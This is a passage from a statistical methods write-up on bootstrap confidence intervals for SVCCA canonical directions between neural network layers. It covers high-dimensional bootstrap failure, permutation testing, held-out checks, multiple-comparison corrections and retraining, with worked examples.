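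The number of retained components also tends to be lower in bootstrap samples than in the full sample. The sum of the $k$ largest eigenvalues is a convex function of the covariance matrix, so its average over bootstrap samples is at least as large as its value in the full sample, apart from a small effect of centring. The total variance stays about the same on average, so fewer components are usually needed to reach 99 percent. *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* proves a related result: when the number of variables is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations, the bootstrapped eigenvalues converge to a fixed distribution that generally differs from that of the sample eigenvalues. The number of retained components may then be consistently too low, even if it hardly varies between bootstrap samples.

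One way to avoid these problems is to compute $Q$ on a separate set of inputs, as Kessler and Levina did with their brain data, and then hold it fixed. The bootstrap then applies to ordinary CCA on fixed variables, which is the case they tested. The intervals describe the coefficients for that particular $Q$ and don't account for how $Q$ would change with another set of inputs. Using separate inputs takes little extra effort for most networks, so this seems the better default.

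If one repeats the decomposition in a layer with more neurons than inputs, a shortcut from Fisher and colleagues saves time. Every row of a bootstrap sample is also a row of the full sample, so it lies in the span of the full sample's singular vectors $V$. One can write the resampled rows as coordinates on $V$, compute a small SVD of those coordinates with singular vectors $A^b$, and recover the bootstrap singular vectors as $VA^b$. For brain images with about 3 million measurements from each of 352 people, this cut the time for 1,000 bootstrap samples from about four days to 47 minutes on a laptop. Because the bootstrap only reuses the original inputs, it cannot produce any variation outside their span.

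### Returning to neurons before matching

Step 4 must come before matching because the entries of $a$ refer to singular vectors, which can change sign or order between bootstrap samples. Suppose the reference has $a=(0.8,\,0.6)$, and a bootstrap sample returns the same two singular vectors with the sign of the second reversed. CCA then returns $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. The two versions of $a$ have a cosine of 0.28, although every neuron has the same coefficient in both. Multiplying by the singular vectors removes this difference and gives every direction the same number of entries, however many components SVCCA retained.

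The number of canonical pairs can still vary between bootstrap samples, because *SVCCA* sets it with a variance cut-off. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, does the same. If the reference has 40 pairs and a bootstrap sample has 37, three reference directions have no partner. Leaving out such samples without mentioning it would make those three directions look more stable than they are. It is better to report each direction's interval along with how often that direction had a partner.

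### Comparing coefficients, loadings and variates on held-out inputs

A wide interval for a coefficient can mean that the direction itself is uncertain, or only that several neurons are interchangeable. To distinguish these cases, one can set aside inputs that neither the reference nor any bootstrap sample uses. Let $H$ be the centred activation matrix of one layer on those inputs, with columns $h_j$, and let $\hat\beta$ and $\tilde\beta$ be a reference direction and its match from a bootstrap sample. Three comparisons are then possible:

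$$\hat\beta_j \text{ with } \tilde\beta_j,\qquad \operatorname{corr}(h_j,H\hat\beta)\text{ with }\operatorname{corr}(h_j,H\tilde\beta),\qquad \operatorname{corr}(H\hat\beta,\,H\tilde\beta).$$

They compare the coefficients, the loadings and the variates. In the earlier example of two neurons with a correlation of 0.99, a leak of 0.1 from the second direction affects the three very differently.

| Quantity | Reference | After the leak |
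|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.30 and 0.71 |
| Loadings | 1.000 and 0.990 | 0.995 and 0.999 |
| Correlation between the variates | | 0.995 |

Here only the coefficients change much, so the two neurons are interchangeable. If the variates also disagree on held-out inputs, the direction itself is unstable, because of a small spectral gap or too few inputs. Stable loadings with unstable variates suggest that the loadings mostly reflect the layer's high-variance components, as in the brain data.

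Held-out inputs are preferable because the variates look more accurate than they are on the inputs used for fitting. Rows left out of a bootstrap sample are not a substitute, because they were used to fit the reference.

### Duplicate rows

Drawing $N$ rows with replacement gives about $N(1-1/e)$ distinct rows, or 63 percent of the inputs. With 1,500 inputs, that is about 948 distinct rows, fewer than the 1,024 combined dimensions of two 512-neuron layers. Each bootstrap sample therefore contains about 77 forced correlations of 1, while the full sample has none.

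Their arbitrary directions take the first 77 positions in every bootstrap sample, so the matching step chooses among directions that carry little information about what the layers share. A single correlation of 1 can also make a similarity score infinite. *Looking Inside LLMs*, for example, replaces the average correlation in SVCCA with a sum of Fisher-transformed correlations, $\operatorname{arctanh}(\rho)$.

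Regularisation can hide forced correlations. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) describes the common practice of adding a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix to keep its inverse stable. The constant also pushes forced correlations slightly below 1, so they look like very strong real ones. The thesis separately warns that some CCA directions may come from spurious correlations between noise variables.

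For these two layers, avoiding forced correlations in the bootstrap takes about 1,620 inputs. A common rule of thumb for CCA on networks is to use more, about five to ten times as many inputs as neurons, mainly to keep unrelated layers from appearing similar. That many would prevent forced correlations, but with five inputs per neuron and a signal with a squared correlation of 0.5, the estimated variate would still be about 32 degrees from the true one.

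The bootstrap adds a less obvious error because it treats the full sample as the population, including any correlations that arose by chance. In the 512-neuron example, the signal's true squared correlation is 0.5 and all the others are 0, but in the sample the signal's correlation is inflated and the largest noise correlation may be nearly as large. The last column of the table gives the multiplier from the large-sample formula for the leak between directions, calculated from these two sample values. With the true correlations, the multiplier is 1.

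| Inputs | Distinct rows in a bootstrap sample | Signal's squared correlation | Largest from noise | Leak multiplier in the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 1,618 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 19 |
| 5,120 | 3,236 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 6,321 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 50,000 | 31,606 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 1.1 |

The first rows are only a rough guide, because the multiplier describes only the nearest noise direction and the formula assumes few variables relative to inputs. The rows suggest that the bootstrap will exaggerate how much a direction moves when there are five or ten inputs per neuron, and that the exaggeration nearly disappears at about a hundred.

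### Evidence that the bootstrap fails in high dimensions

The same problem is better studied in regression. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, examined intervals for a single regression coefficient when the number of predictors $p$ is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations $n$. Their results are directly relevant to CCA with a single variable on one side. El Karoui and Purdom also resampled whole rows, as the CCA bootstrap does.

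They found that the intervals become too wide. For least squares with normally distributed predictors, the bootstrap overestimated the variance by a factor of about 1.3 at $p/n=0.3$. At $p/n=0.5$, their theory gives a factor of about 3, and the intervals in their simulations were 80 percent wider than necessary. Nominal 95 percent intervals then almost never missed the true value but had little power to detect real effects. Above $p/n=0.63$, a bootstrap sample usually has fewer distinct rows than predictors, so the regression has no unique solution.

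The width of bootstrap intervals also depends on how the rows are distributed. When El Karoui and Purdom multiplied each row of normal predictors by its own random factor, some intervals were 15 percent too wide at $p/n=0.1$ and up to 3.5 times the correct width at $p/n=0.5$. Activation matrices may behave like this, since some inputs produce much stronger responses than others across a whole layer.

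The results for PCA give reason to doubt that CCA always errs in this fairly safe direction, where researchers would miss real effects but rarely report false ones. In simulations where no eigenvalue stood out, *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* found that the bootstrap overestimated the variance of the largest one by a factor of 4 at $p/n=0.1$ and up to 60 at 0.5. Percentile intervals still missed the true eigenvalue most of the time unless it was very large, because the estimates were biased and the bootstrap did not measure the bias correctly. CCA's largest coefficients have a similar bias.

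The bootstrap was also unreliable for the gap between the first two eigenvalues. A researcher who chooses the SVCCA cut-off at an apparent gap in the spectrum therefore cannot rely on bootstrap intervals to confirm that the gap is real.

Both papers attribute the failure to the random weights that resampling puts on the rows. Counting some rows three times and others not at all changes the shape of a high-dimensional dataset, so a bootstrap sample no longer resembles a new sample from the same source. The effect averages out when the data has few dimensions.

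### Possible remedies

Using more inputs is the simplest remedy, since it addresses both sampling error and duplicate rows. Keeping fewer singular vectors also works, but it changes what the coefficients mean. With 50 components per layer, a bootstrap sample from 1,500 inputs has about 19 distinct rows per component, compared with fewer than two per neuron before truncation.

El Karoui and Purdom tried changing the weights. The ordinary bootstrap gives each row a whole-number count that approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. They used

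$$w_i=1-\alpha+\alpha\,\mathrm{Poisson}(1)$$

instead, and chose $\alpha$ so that the average bootstrap variance matched the theoretical one. The required values ranged from 0.99 at $p/n=0.1$ to 0.92 at $p/n=0.5$, and the resulting 95 percent intervals missed the true coefficient in 5 to 6 percent of simulations. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, every row keeps some weight. The same scheme would therefore prevent forced perfect correlations in CCA as long as the full sample has none.

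This method is hard to apply to networks. At $p/n=0.5$, setting $\alpha$ to 0.95 instead of 0.92 makes the expected variance about 30 percent too large, and the correct $\alpha$ depends on the distribution of the predictors. El Karoui and Purdom treat the method as a proof of principle. Applying it to CCA would also require a new derivation, and the right $\alpha$ might differ between directions.

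Subsampling draws fewer than $N$ rows without replacement, which avoids duplicates but still leaves too few rows. A subsample of half of 1,500 inputs has 750 rows, fewer than the 948 distinct rows in a bootstrap sample. Subsampling can fix the bootstrap when eigenvalues are tied, according to *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, but the existing theory requires subsamples much larger than the number of variables.

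Other statisticians have replaced resampling with simulation from a fitted model. Lopes and Blandino (2017), in *Bootstrapping spectral statistics in high dimensions*, argue that a full high-dimensional distribution cannot be estimated well from the data without such a model. Their method estimates a few features of the distribution and simulates new data from them. *A Bootstrap Method for Spectral Statistics in High-Dimensional Elliptical Models* (2022) extends the approach to data whose rows vary in overall size, and its method is accurate in simulations where ordinary resampling fails. But these methods target statistics computed from eigenvalues, and *Computationally tractable nonparametric bootstrap of high-dimensional sample covariance matrices* (2024) likewise describes a literature concerned mainly with the largest eigenvalues. An interval for a neuron's coefficient also requires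 accurate directions, so none of this work provides a ready-made method for SVCCA.

### Resampling whole documents and images

All of these calculations count independent inputs, not tokens or image positions. Resampling tokens or positions individually treats them as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow.

For an average over rows, the standard correction multiplies the variance by

$$1+(m-1)\,r,$$

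where $m$ is the number of rows per document and $r$ is the correlation between rows of the same document. With 2,000 documents of 20 tokens each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The 40,000 rows then carry about as much information as 8,300 independent ones, and intervals based on single tokens would be less than half as wide as they should be. If a variate depends only on the topic of the document, $r$ is close to 1 and the effective sample size is only 2,000. The correction for a canonical coefficient would differ in detail, but dependence affects it in the same way.

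The remedy is to draw whole documents with replacement, including all of a document's tokens each time it is drawn. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) similarly estimates the importance of individual model components by resampling groups of prompts with a common vocabulary 10,000 times, keeping all the paired conditions in each group together. Any earlier split of the data should also keep documents whole, because the held-out set is not a fair test if it contains tokens from the same documents as the fitting set.

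Independent samples are especially easy to miscount in convolutional layers, for which Google's SVCCA code includes a separate tutorial. Suppose a layer has 512 channels, each producing an output at 256 positions in the image. If each position is a row, 1,000 images give 256,000 rows, or 500 per channel, but fewer than two independent images per channel. If each combination of channel and position is a column instead, the rows are independent, but the matrix has 131,072 columns and only 1,000 rows. Averaging each channel over positions gives 1,000 independent rows and 512 columns, but discards all information about location.

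### Variation over neurons

Even a perfect bootstrap over inputs applies only to the networks and neurons analyzed. Measuring other sources of variation requires separate experiments, and some quantities cannot be compared in all of them.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Both networks | Coefficients, loadings and variates |
| Which neurons are recorded | Inputs and both networks | Variates |
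| Training run of one network | Inputs and the other network | Variates, and coefficients in the other network |

Missing neurons are mainly a problem for neuroscientists, who can record only a small part of a brain area. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, studied how this affects SVCCA with ten components on each side. They kept the inputs fixed and modelled the recorded neurons as random combinations of the full population. Each principal component then corresponds to a pattern of values over the inputs, and they examined how well the recorded neurons reproduce the population's patterns.

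Let $Q_{ij}$ be the expected squared overlap between recorded pattern $i$ and population pattern $j$ (this $Q$ is unrelated to the matrix of singular vectors). Let $\tilde M_{ja}$ be the squared overlap between population pattern $j$ and pattern $a$ of the model under comparison. The overlap that an experiment finds on average is

$$M_{ia}=\sum_j Q_{ij}\tilde M_{ja},$$

and the similarity score is one tenth of the sum of the first ten rows and columns of $M$. With few neurons, each recorded pattern spreads over many population patterns, an effect known as delocalisation. If the model and the brain area are identical but only 60 percent of the recorded top ten patterns lies within the population's top ten, the score is 0.6 instead of 1.

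Too few neurons therefore make representations look less similar, while too few inputs make them look more similar. Adding inputs does little to correct for missing neurons. Kang and colleagues found that the number of reliable leading patterns depends mostly on the number of recorded neurons and only slightly on the number of inputs.

The loss can reverse a comparison. In one simulation with 200 inputs, one model shared the brain's first three patterns, and another shared the next three more strongly. The second model had the higher true similarity but scored lower with only 30 recorded neurons, because patterns with less variance delocalise sooner. Kang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the population overlaps by assuming the variances follow a power law. In simulations with about 20 neurons and a true similarity of 1, the corrected estimate was close to 1. On recordings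 from the visual area V2, reduced from 103 neurons to 20, the correction consistently raised the estimated similarity, although the true value is unknown.

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial layer, so this problem arises mainly when they select a subset, as Wang and colleagues did with their language models. Their selection was not random, so the formula does not apply directly, but adding or removing neurons can still change the coefficients of all the others. The only option is to compare the variates from different subsets. Bootstrapping the neurons does not work because drawing the same neuron twice creates two identical columns, whose separate coefficients are undefined.

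### Variation over training runs

Two networks with the same design and similar performance can also represent the same inputs differently. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen even when two models assign almost the same probabilities to every answer. In one constructed example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is only 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the models' final representations is 0.001.

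The proof uses the fact that when a classifier is very confident, its predictions depend very little on how the classes are arranged. If a model assigns very high probability to "truck" for an image, that probability will be nearly the same whether the cluster of trucks lies next to the ships or the horses. Rearranging the clusters can therefore produce a representation that no linear map can turn into the original, with almost no change in the predictions.

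Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two training runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. In one run, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The networks had only two dimensions in their final representation, which leaves little room for ten classes and probably makes such rearrangements more common. The divergence between the two runs' predictions was about 1.1, so this example shows that networks can perform equally well with different representations, but not that they can make nearly identical predictions with them. In a simpler synthetic task, wider networks had more similar representations. All of these results concern final layers.

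A narrow bootstrap interval could therefore describe a direction that exists only for one pair of trained networks. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) states this limit for its own intervals, which come from resampling test problems but not training runs and so "do not represent training-seed uncertainty". The Multi-Bootstrap in *The MultiBERTs* (2021) resamples random seeds and test examples together, but it was built for average performance, which is easy to compare across runs.

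Coefficients are harder to compare because neurons do not correspond across runs. One option is to keep one network fixed, pair it with several retrained versions of the other, and check whether the same neurons in the fixed network have large coefficients in every pairing. If they do not, the supposed shared feature depends on which retrained version is used. For the retrained networks, only the variates are comparable.

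*Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Learned Feature Embeddings* (Sankaran, 2022) comes closest to including training in a bootstrap. The method resamples the training data, trains a new network on each resample, and runs all the networks on the same held-out inputs. It then reduces each network's output by SVD, aligns the results by Procrustes rotation, and draws a confidence region around each input's position, so it doesn't need to compare neurons across networks.

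In a simple simulation with two true dimensions, the 95 percent regions contained the true positions 95.2 percent of the time. A version that saves computation by training only one network and simulating the rest of the variation reached 96.4 percent. But the "networks" in that simulation were noisy versions of an SVD. In a more realistic simulation with images, where the true positions were unknown, the single-network version appeared to underestimate the uncertainty for every type of network. This supports retraining, although Sankaran studied the principal components of one network at a time, not directions shared by two networks.

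### What researchers have tested on networks

No published study appears to have bootstrapped SVCCA directions and aligned them before computing intervals. Support for applying combootcca to networks therefore comes from statistical reasoning and tests on other kinds of data. Even Wu and colleagues, who interpret sparse CCA coefficients on language-model data, illustrate their choice of the number of directions with singular values from one draw of 3,000 samples.

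Several studies do bootstrap related quantities. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) took directions that predict chemical properties in a model of molecules and refitted them on 100 bootstrap samples. The median cosine with the original direction was close to 1 for nearly all properties. These directions are easier to match than canonical ones because each has a label that fixes its sign and identity. The paper also warns that a stable direction may still reflect a confounding variable. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers language models towards particular languages, defines a stability score for a whole subspace from its principal angles, so individual directions don't need to be matched. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses resampled inputs to repeat the search for a concept that describes a neuron, and records how often each concept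 is chosen.

Such checks can miss instability if they average the bootstrap directions before comparing them with the original. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) recomputes the principal components of a weather model's activations in 1,000 bootstrap samples, then takes the cosine between each original component and the average of its bootstrap versions. Averaging cancels most of the scatter. If every bootstrap version were tilted by 60 degrees in a random direction, each would have a cosine of only 0.5 with the original, but their average would have a cosine above 0.99. The distribution of the separate cosines would show the instability.

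*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) bootstraps a different similarity score, centred kernel alignment, by resampling image–text pairs. It finds small standard errors and a bias that shrinks as the samples grow from 500 to 5,000 pairs. The paper acknowledges that it measures this bias against the average of its own 5,000-pair bootstrap samples. This comparison would therefore miss any error that duplicate rows cause at that size.

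Networks would allow a much stronger test of bootstrap intervals, because researchers can process far more inputs than any one analysis needs. They could run two networks on a million images and treat the SVCCA directions from the full set as the truth. They could then draw 200 samples of 10,000 images, compute bootstrap intervals from each, and count how often the intervals contain the full-set coefficients. With 1,000 bootstrap samples for each sample of images, this would take 200,000 fits and estimate a coverage of 95 percent to within about 3 percentage points. Unlike the existing simulations, the test would use real activations, with their distributions and closely spaced correlations.

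## Using intervals to decide what may be interpreted

An interval for a neuron's coefficient is useful only if the direction exists and new inputs would reproduce it, so several checks should come first. The table arranges them in a five-step procedure. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the last column separates published results from new proposals.

| Step | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
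| 1. Chance | Keep pairs, in order, until the adjusted *p*-value exceeds 0.05 | Published test by Winkler and colleagues |
| 2. New inputs | Drop pairs whose correlation on held-out inputs is below 90 percent of the original | Theory predicts the drop; the cut-off is new |
| 3. Grouping | Merge neighbouring pairs that trade places in over 1 percent of bootstrap samples, and read them only as a subspace | Precedents in climate science; the trigger is new |
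| 4. Neurons | In a separate pair, name only neurons whose corrected intervals exclude zero | Kessler and Levina tested uncorrected 95 percent intervals |
| 5. Training | Retrain the networks if the claim concerns an architecture or task | Established concern; no tested method for coefficients |

An invented example shows how the steps work together. Its results roughly agree with the formulas in the theory section for independent images and normal data. Network A has a layer of 60 neurons and network B has a layer of 5, so CCA returns five pairs. An analyst fits CCA on 4,000 images and keeps another 4,000 for checking. The true correlations, which the analyst does not know, are 0.80, 0.50, 0.485, 0.08 and 0.

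| Pair | Correlation, fitted images | Adjusted *p*-value | Correlation, held-out images | Trades places | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.804 | 0.0005 | 0.80 | Never | Direction |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.0005 | 0.48 | With pair 3, 20% | Plane with pair 3 |
| 3 | 0.498 | 0.0005 | 0.47 | With pair 2, 20% | Plane with pair 2 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Not checked | Fails step 2 |
| 5 | 0.118 | 0.49 | Not checked | Not checked | Fails step 1 |

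### Counting the pairs that exceed chance

The obvious permutation test repeatedly shuffles the rows of one activation matrix and reruns CCA, then compares each observed correlation with the shuffled correlations in the same position. This works for the first canonical pair but not for later ones because, as Winkler and colleagues explain, the shuffled data still contain the variance that earlier pairs accounted for.

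Pair 5 in the example would look significant against the shuffled data, even though its correlation of 0.118 is noise. In the real data, signals occupy the top positions and noise fills only the rest. In the shuffled data, noise fills all five positions, so the fifth correlation is the smallest of five noise values and averages only about 0.09.

The stepwise test removes the earlier pairs before shuffling. To test pair $k$, one does the following.

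1. Run CCA once and replace each layer's neurons with its canonical variates. In the wider layer, also keep the dimensions that have no partner.
2. Remove the first $k-1$ variates from both sides.
3. Shuffle the rows of one side, rerun CCA on what remains, and record the test statistic. Repeat this many times.
4. Take the share of results, including the unshuffled one, that are at least as large as the observed statistic.
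5. Report the largest such share for any pair up to $k$ as the adjusted *p*-value.

The last rule prevents a weak pair from being significant when a stronger one is not. Because testing stops at the first failure, the rule also keeps the chance of any false positive at 5 percent without further correction. Winkler and colleagues warn against applying a false discovery rate correction to the unadjusted *p*-values, since that could accept a weak pair while rejecting a stronger one.

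In simulations with 100 observations of two unrelated sets of 16 and 20 variables, the simple test with unadjusted *p*-values gave at least one false positive in 18.3 percent of runs, compared with 4.7 percent for the full procedure. Omitting the wider set's extra dimensions in step 1 raised the rate to 91 percent. This mistake is easy to make with layers of unequal width.

There are two common test statistics. Roy's uses only the largest remaining correlation, while Wilks' combines all the remaining ones:

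$$\lambda_k=-\sum_{i\ge k}\ln(1-r_i^2),$$

up to a constant factor. In simulations with a signal in one pair, Roy's detected it in 58 percent of runs and Wilks' in 42 percent. When weaker signals were spread over half the pairs, Wilks' detected the first in 83 percent of runs and Roy's in 37 percent. Wilks' is probably the better default for two similar networks, which may share many signals.

In the example, the first three pairs each have a *p*-value of 0.0005, the smallest possible with 1,999 shuffles. For pair 4, $\lambda_4$ is 0.0365, while shuffled data give about 0.029 on average. The *p*-value is 0.03, so pair 4 passes. Pair 5 has a *p*-value of 0.49 and fails.

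Regressing the same unwanted variables, such as image brightness and contrast, out of both layers can invalidate the test. It makes the rows dependent, and ordinary shuffling then produces too many false positives. With 15 of these variables and 100 observations, Winkler and colleagues found a false positive in 84 percent of runs. The rate fell to about 8 percent with 20 variables and 1,000 observations, so the problem is much smaller in large samples. They also give a correction that works at both sizes.

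The other mistake is treating related rows as independent. Words should stay within their documents, which means exchanging whole documents of equal length. For recordings over time, *The Platonic Brain* (2026) gives an example in its comparison of models of electrical brain activity. It shifts one model's entire sequence of time windows relative to the other's and moves windows that pass the end back to the beginning. Each window keeps its neighbours, so a slow drift in both recordings is less likely to be mistaken for a real match.

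### Checking the correlations on held-out images

Passing the permutation test shows that some correlation exists, but not that CCA has found its direction accurately. The second step is to apply the fitted directions to held-out images and check for a large drop in correlation.

The 90 percent cut-off is a judgement. For the two 512-neuron layers in the theory section, with 10,000 inputs and a squared correlation of 0.5, the correlation on new inputs is about 90 percent of the fitted one, and each direction is 14 degrees from the true one. With 5,000 inputs, these figures are 79 percent and about 21 degrees. Someone who needs less accuracy could choose a lower cut-off, ideally before seeing the results.

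The first three pairs retain at least 94 percent of their correlations, but pair 4's correlation drops from 0.149 to 0.04. Pair 4 has a true correlation of 0.08, but its estimated direction in network A is about 60 degrees from the true one. Interpreting its coefficients would therefore mean interpreting mostly noise, even though the *p*-value is below 0.05.

### Grouping pairs that trade places

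The third step is to check for small spectral gaps, which held-out correlations can miss. Climate researchers have long had this problem with principal components, which they call empirical orthogonal functions. Gille, in *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, advises treating neighbouring components that explain nearly the same variance as a coupled pair, and adds that being coupled does not make them meaningless. *On sampling errors in empirical orthogonal functions* (2005) derives how a component's error grows as its eigenvalue gets closer to the next one.

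The same reasoning applies to canonical pairs, because when correlations are tied, CCA determines only the space that their variates span. In *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Miao, Qu and Zhang (2026) study a method related to CCA for measurements taken at different locations. Their error bounds also relate the stability of directions to how well separated the true associations are.

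The matching step in combootcca already records when two directions swap, so the swap rate needs no extra computation. The limit on this rate has to be low because matching counts a swap only when the tilt within the plane exceeds 45 degrees. For two neighbouring pairs with normally distributed errors, a swap rate of 5 percent means that about half the replicates are tilted by more than 12 degrees. At the example's swap rate of 20 percent, nearly half are still tilted by more than 20 degrees after matching. If pair 2 swaps with pair 3 and pair 3 with pair 4, pairs 2, 3 and 4 belong in one group.

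Each direction or group should also be accurate enough to interpret. A reasonable requirement is that the cosine of the largest principal angle between the replicate and the reference is at least 0.9 in 95 percent of bootstrap samples. This is the 10 percent error, or 26 degrees, that Helmer and colleagues allowed. A group that fails might pass if the next canonical pair is added to it.

The angles should compare variates, not coefficient vectors. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that the angle between an estimated coefficient vector and the true one can take almost any value, depending on how the neurons correlate within their layer. With $\hat U$ and $\tilde U$ again as the orthonormal bases of the reference and replicate variates, now computed on the held-out images, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $\hat U^\top\tilde U$, as *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis*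 (2024) sets out. One bootstrap sample in the example might give, for pairs 2 and 3,

$$\hat U^\top\tilde U=\begin{pmatrix}0.80&-0.57\\0.57&0.80\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each new variate correlates at only 0.80 with its counterpart, an angle of 37 degrees, but both singular values are 0.98, so the two planes are about 11 degrees apart. In 95 percent of bootstrap samples, the largest principal angle in network A is below 14 degrees, so the plane can be interpreted even though its individual axes cannot. Pair 1 can be interpreted on its own because its variate correlates with the reference at 0.99 or more in 95 percent of samples.

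The analyst can say that the networks share this plane, and can plot where the images fall in it. Describing which neurons contribute to the plane is harder. A neuron with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4 on the two axes has a combined length of 0.5, and rotating the axes within the plane does not change it. But a length is never negative, so its bootstrap interval would exclude zero even for an irrelevant neuron. A valid test would have to compare the length with the lengths that noise alone produces.

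### Naming neurons in a separate pair

Only pair 1 reaches the fourth step. It has 60 coefficients in network A and 5 in network B. If all 65 were truly zero, about three of their 95 percent intervals would exclude zero by chance. Kessler and Levina did not correct for this in their brain data, but they suggest two options for future work.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of intervals. For 65 intervals, a total of 5 percent becomes 0.077 percent per interval, so the analyst needs 99.92 percent intervals. The table assumes uncorrelated neurons with unit variance, which gives each coefficient a standard error of about 0.012.

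| Neuron in network A | Estimate | 95% interval | Corrected interval | Named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.74 | Yes |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.46 to 0.54 | Yes |
| 31 | 0.42 | 0.40 to 0.44 | 0.38 to 0.46 | Yes |
| 44 | −0.28 | −0.30 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.24 | Yes |
| 19 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.07 | No |
| 52 | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.05 | No |

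In network B, two of the five neurons pass, with coefficients of 0.90 and −0.43. Without the correction, neuron 19 would also have passed, even though its true coefficient is zero.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false names on the list instead of the chance of any false name. It compares the seventh smallest of 65 *p*-values, for instance, with $0.05\times7/65=0.0054$. Neuron 19 ranks seventh with a *p*-value of about 0.012, so the list stays the same. The procedure is valid for independent or positively dependent tests, but Kessler and Levina say it is unclear how tests of canonical coefficients depend on each other. They suggest estimating the dependence from the bootstrap replicates.

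Corrected percentile intervals need far more replicates than uncorrected ones. With 10,000 replicates, only about four lie beyond each limit of a 99.92 percent interval, so the limits are noisy. Two 512-neuron layers have 1,024 coefficients per canonical pair, and getting five replicates beyond each limit would then take roughly 200,000. The accuracy of the intervals this far into the tails is also untested, so there is some reason to doubt that a neuron's coefficient differs from zero when its corrected interval barely excludes zero.

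### Repeating the training

The analyst can now claim that these two trained networks share a direction, and that four neurons in network A contribute to it. The analyst would need new training runs to support the much broader claim that networks of this design learn this feature.

Suppose the analyst keeps network A, retrains network B ten times from different starting weights, and repeats the procedure for each new version of B. Neurons 7, 12 and 31 pass in all ten runs, but neuron 44 passes in only three. The plane from pairs 2 and 3 turns by more than 40 degrees in six runs. Neurons 7, 12 and 31 belong to a feature that network A shares with most versions of B, while the results for neuron 44 and the plane depend on the version. Even ten passes in ten runs are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true pass rate as low as 74 percent.

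These runs still use only one version of network A, so a claim about the task in general requires retraining A as well. Only the variates can then be compared across runs.

### Stable directions without a meaning

The most serious objection to the procedure is that a coefficient can be reliably different from zero in a direction that does not correspond to anything the network represents as a unit. This is correct, and more data would not help. Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009), in *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, make the same argument about principal components in climate science, and they assume the probability distributions are known exactly to rule out sampling error. In one of their examples, a planet moves on an elliptical orbit, and the first and second components lie along the long and short axes of the ellipse. Both axes are real properties of the orbit, but a model of motion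 along the long axis alone would be a poor theory of how planets move.

Principal components have to be orthogonal, whether or not the underlying processes are. CCA has a similar constraint, since the variates within a layer must be uncorrelated. Suppose two networks each have one neuron for sheep and one for grass, and the two concepts correlate at 0.6 across the images. Each concept has variance 1, and each neuron adds independent noise with variance 0.4. By symmetry, the canonical directions are the sum and the difference of the two neurons, with correlations of

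$$\frac{1.6}{1.6+0.4}=0.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.4}=0.5 .$$

The gap is wide and all the coefficients are clearly non-zero, so both directions would pass every step with enough images. Yet neither direction represents sheep or grass alone, and calling the first one a "pasture feature" would suggest that the networks combine the two concepts when they keep them in separate neurons.

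*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a useful way to classify such errors. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. The paper distinguishes estimation error from three other problems: no available explanation may fit well, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the measured quantity may not be the one the claim is about. Bootstrap intervals address only estimation error, so they do not address the sheep example, which is a case of the last problem.

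If a direction is supposed to reflect learning, the analyst should also repeat the comparison on networks with random weights and see whether a similar variate appears. In the paper's demonstration, a simple classifier could partly predict the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights. Two untrained image networks could likewise share a stable direction because both respond to brightness.

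Whether a network uses a direction is a separate question, which requires an intervention. The coefficients describe how to read a variate from the activations, and adding them to the activations would usually change other variates too. Adding a multiple $\delta$ of $\Sigma_x\beta_1$ avoids this because

$$\beta_k^\top(\delta\,\Sigma_x\beta_1)=\begin{cases}\delta & k=1\\ 0 & k\neq1.\end{cases}$$

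This shifts the first variate by $\delta$ and leaves the others unchanged. If the network's output then changes, later layers respond to that shift. This does not show that the direction is a natural unit, because shifting the sum of sheep and grass would probably change the output too.

### Real coefficients that the intervals miss

Another objection is that the procedure will miss neurons that matter. Sampling error shrinks large coefficients, and the correction for multiple comparisons widens the intervals. Treating the four named neurons as a complete list would be a mistake.

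The procedure supports only positive claims. A neuron missing from the list may contribute nothing, or too little for the data to show. The analyst can make this limit explicit by reporting the smallest coefficient the intervals would probably detect. In the example, a true coefficient of 0.04 would pass the corrected test about half the time, and one of 0.05 about 80 percent of the time.

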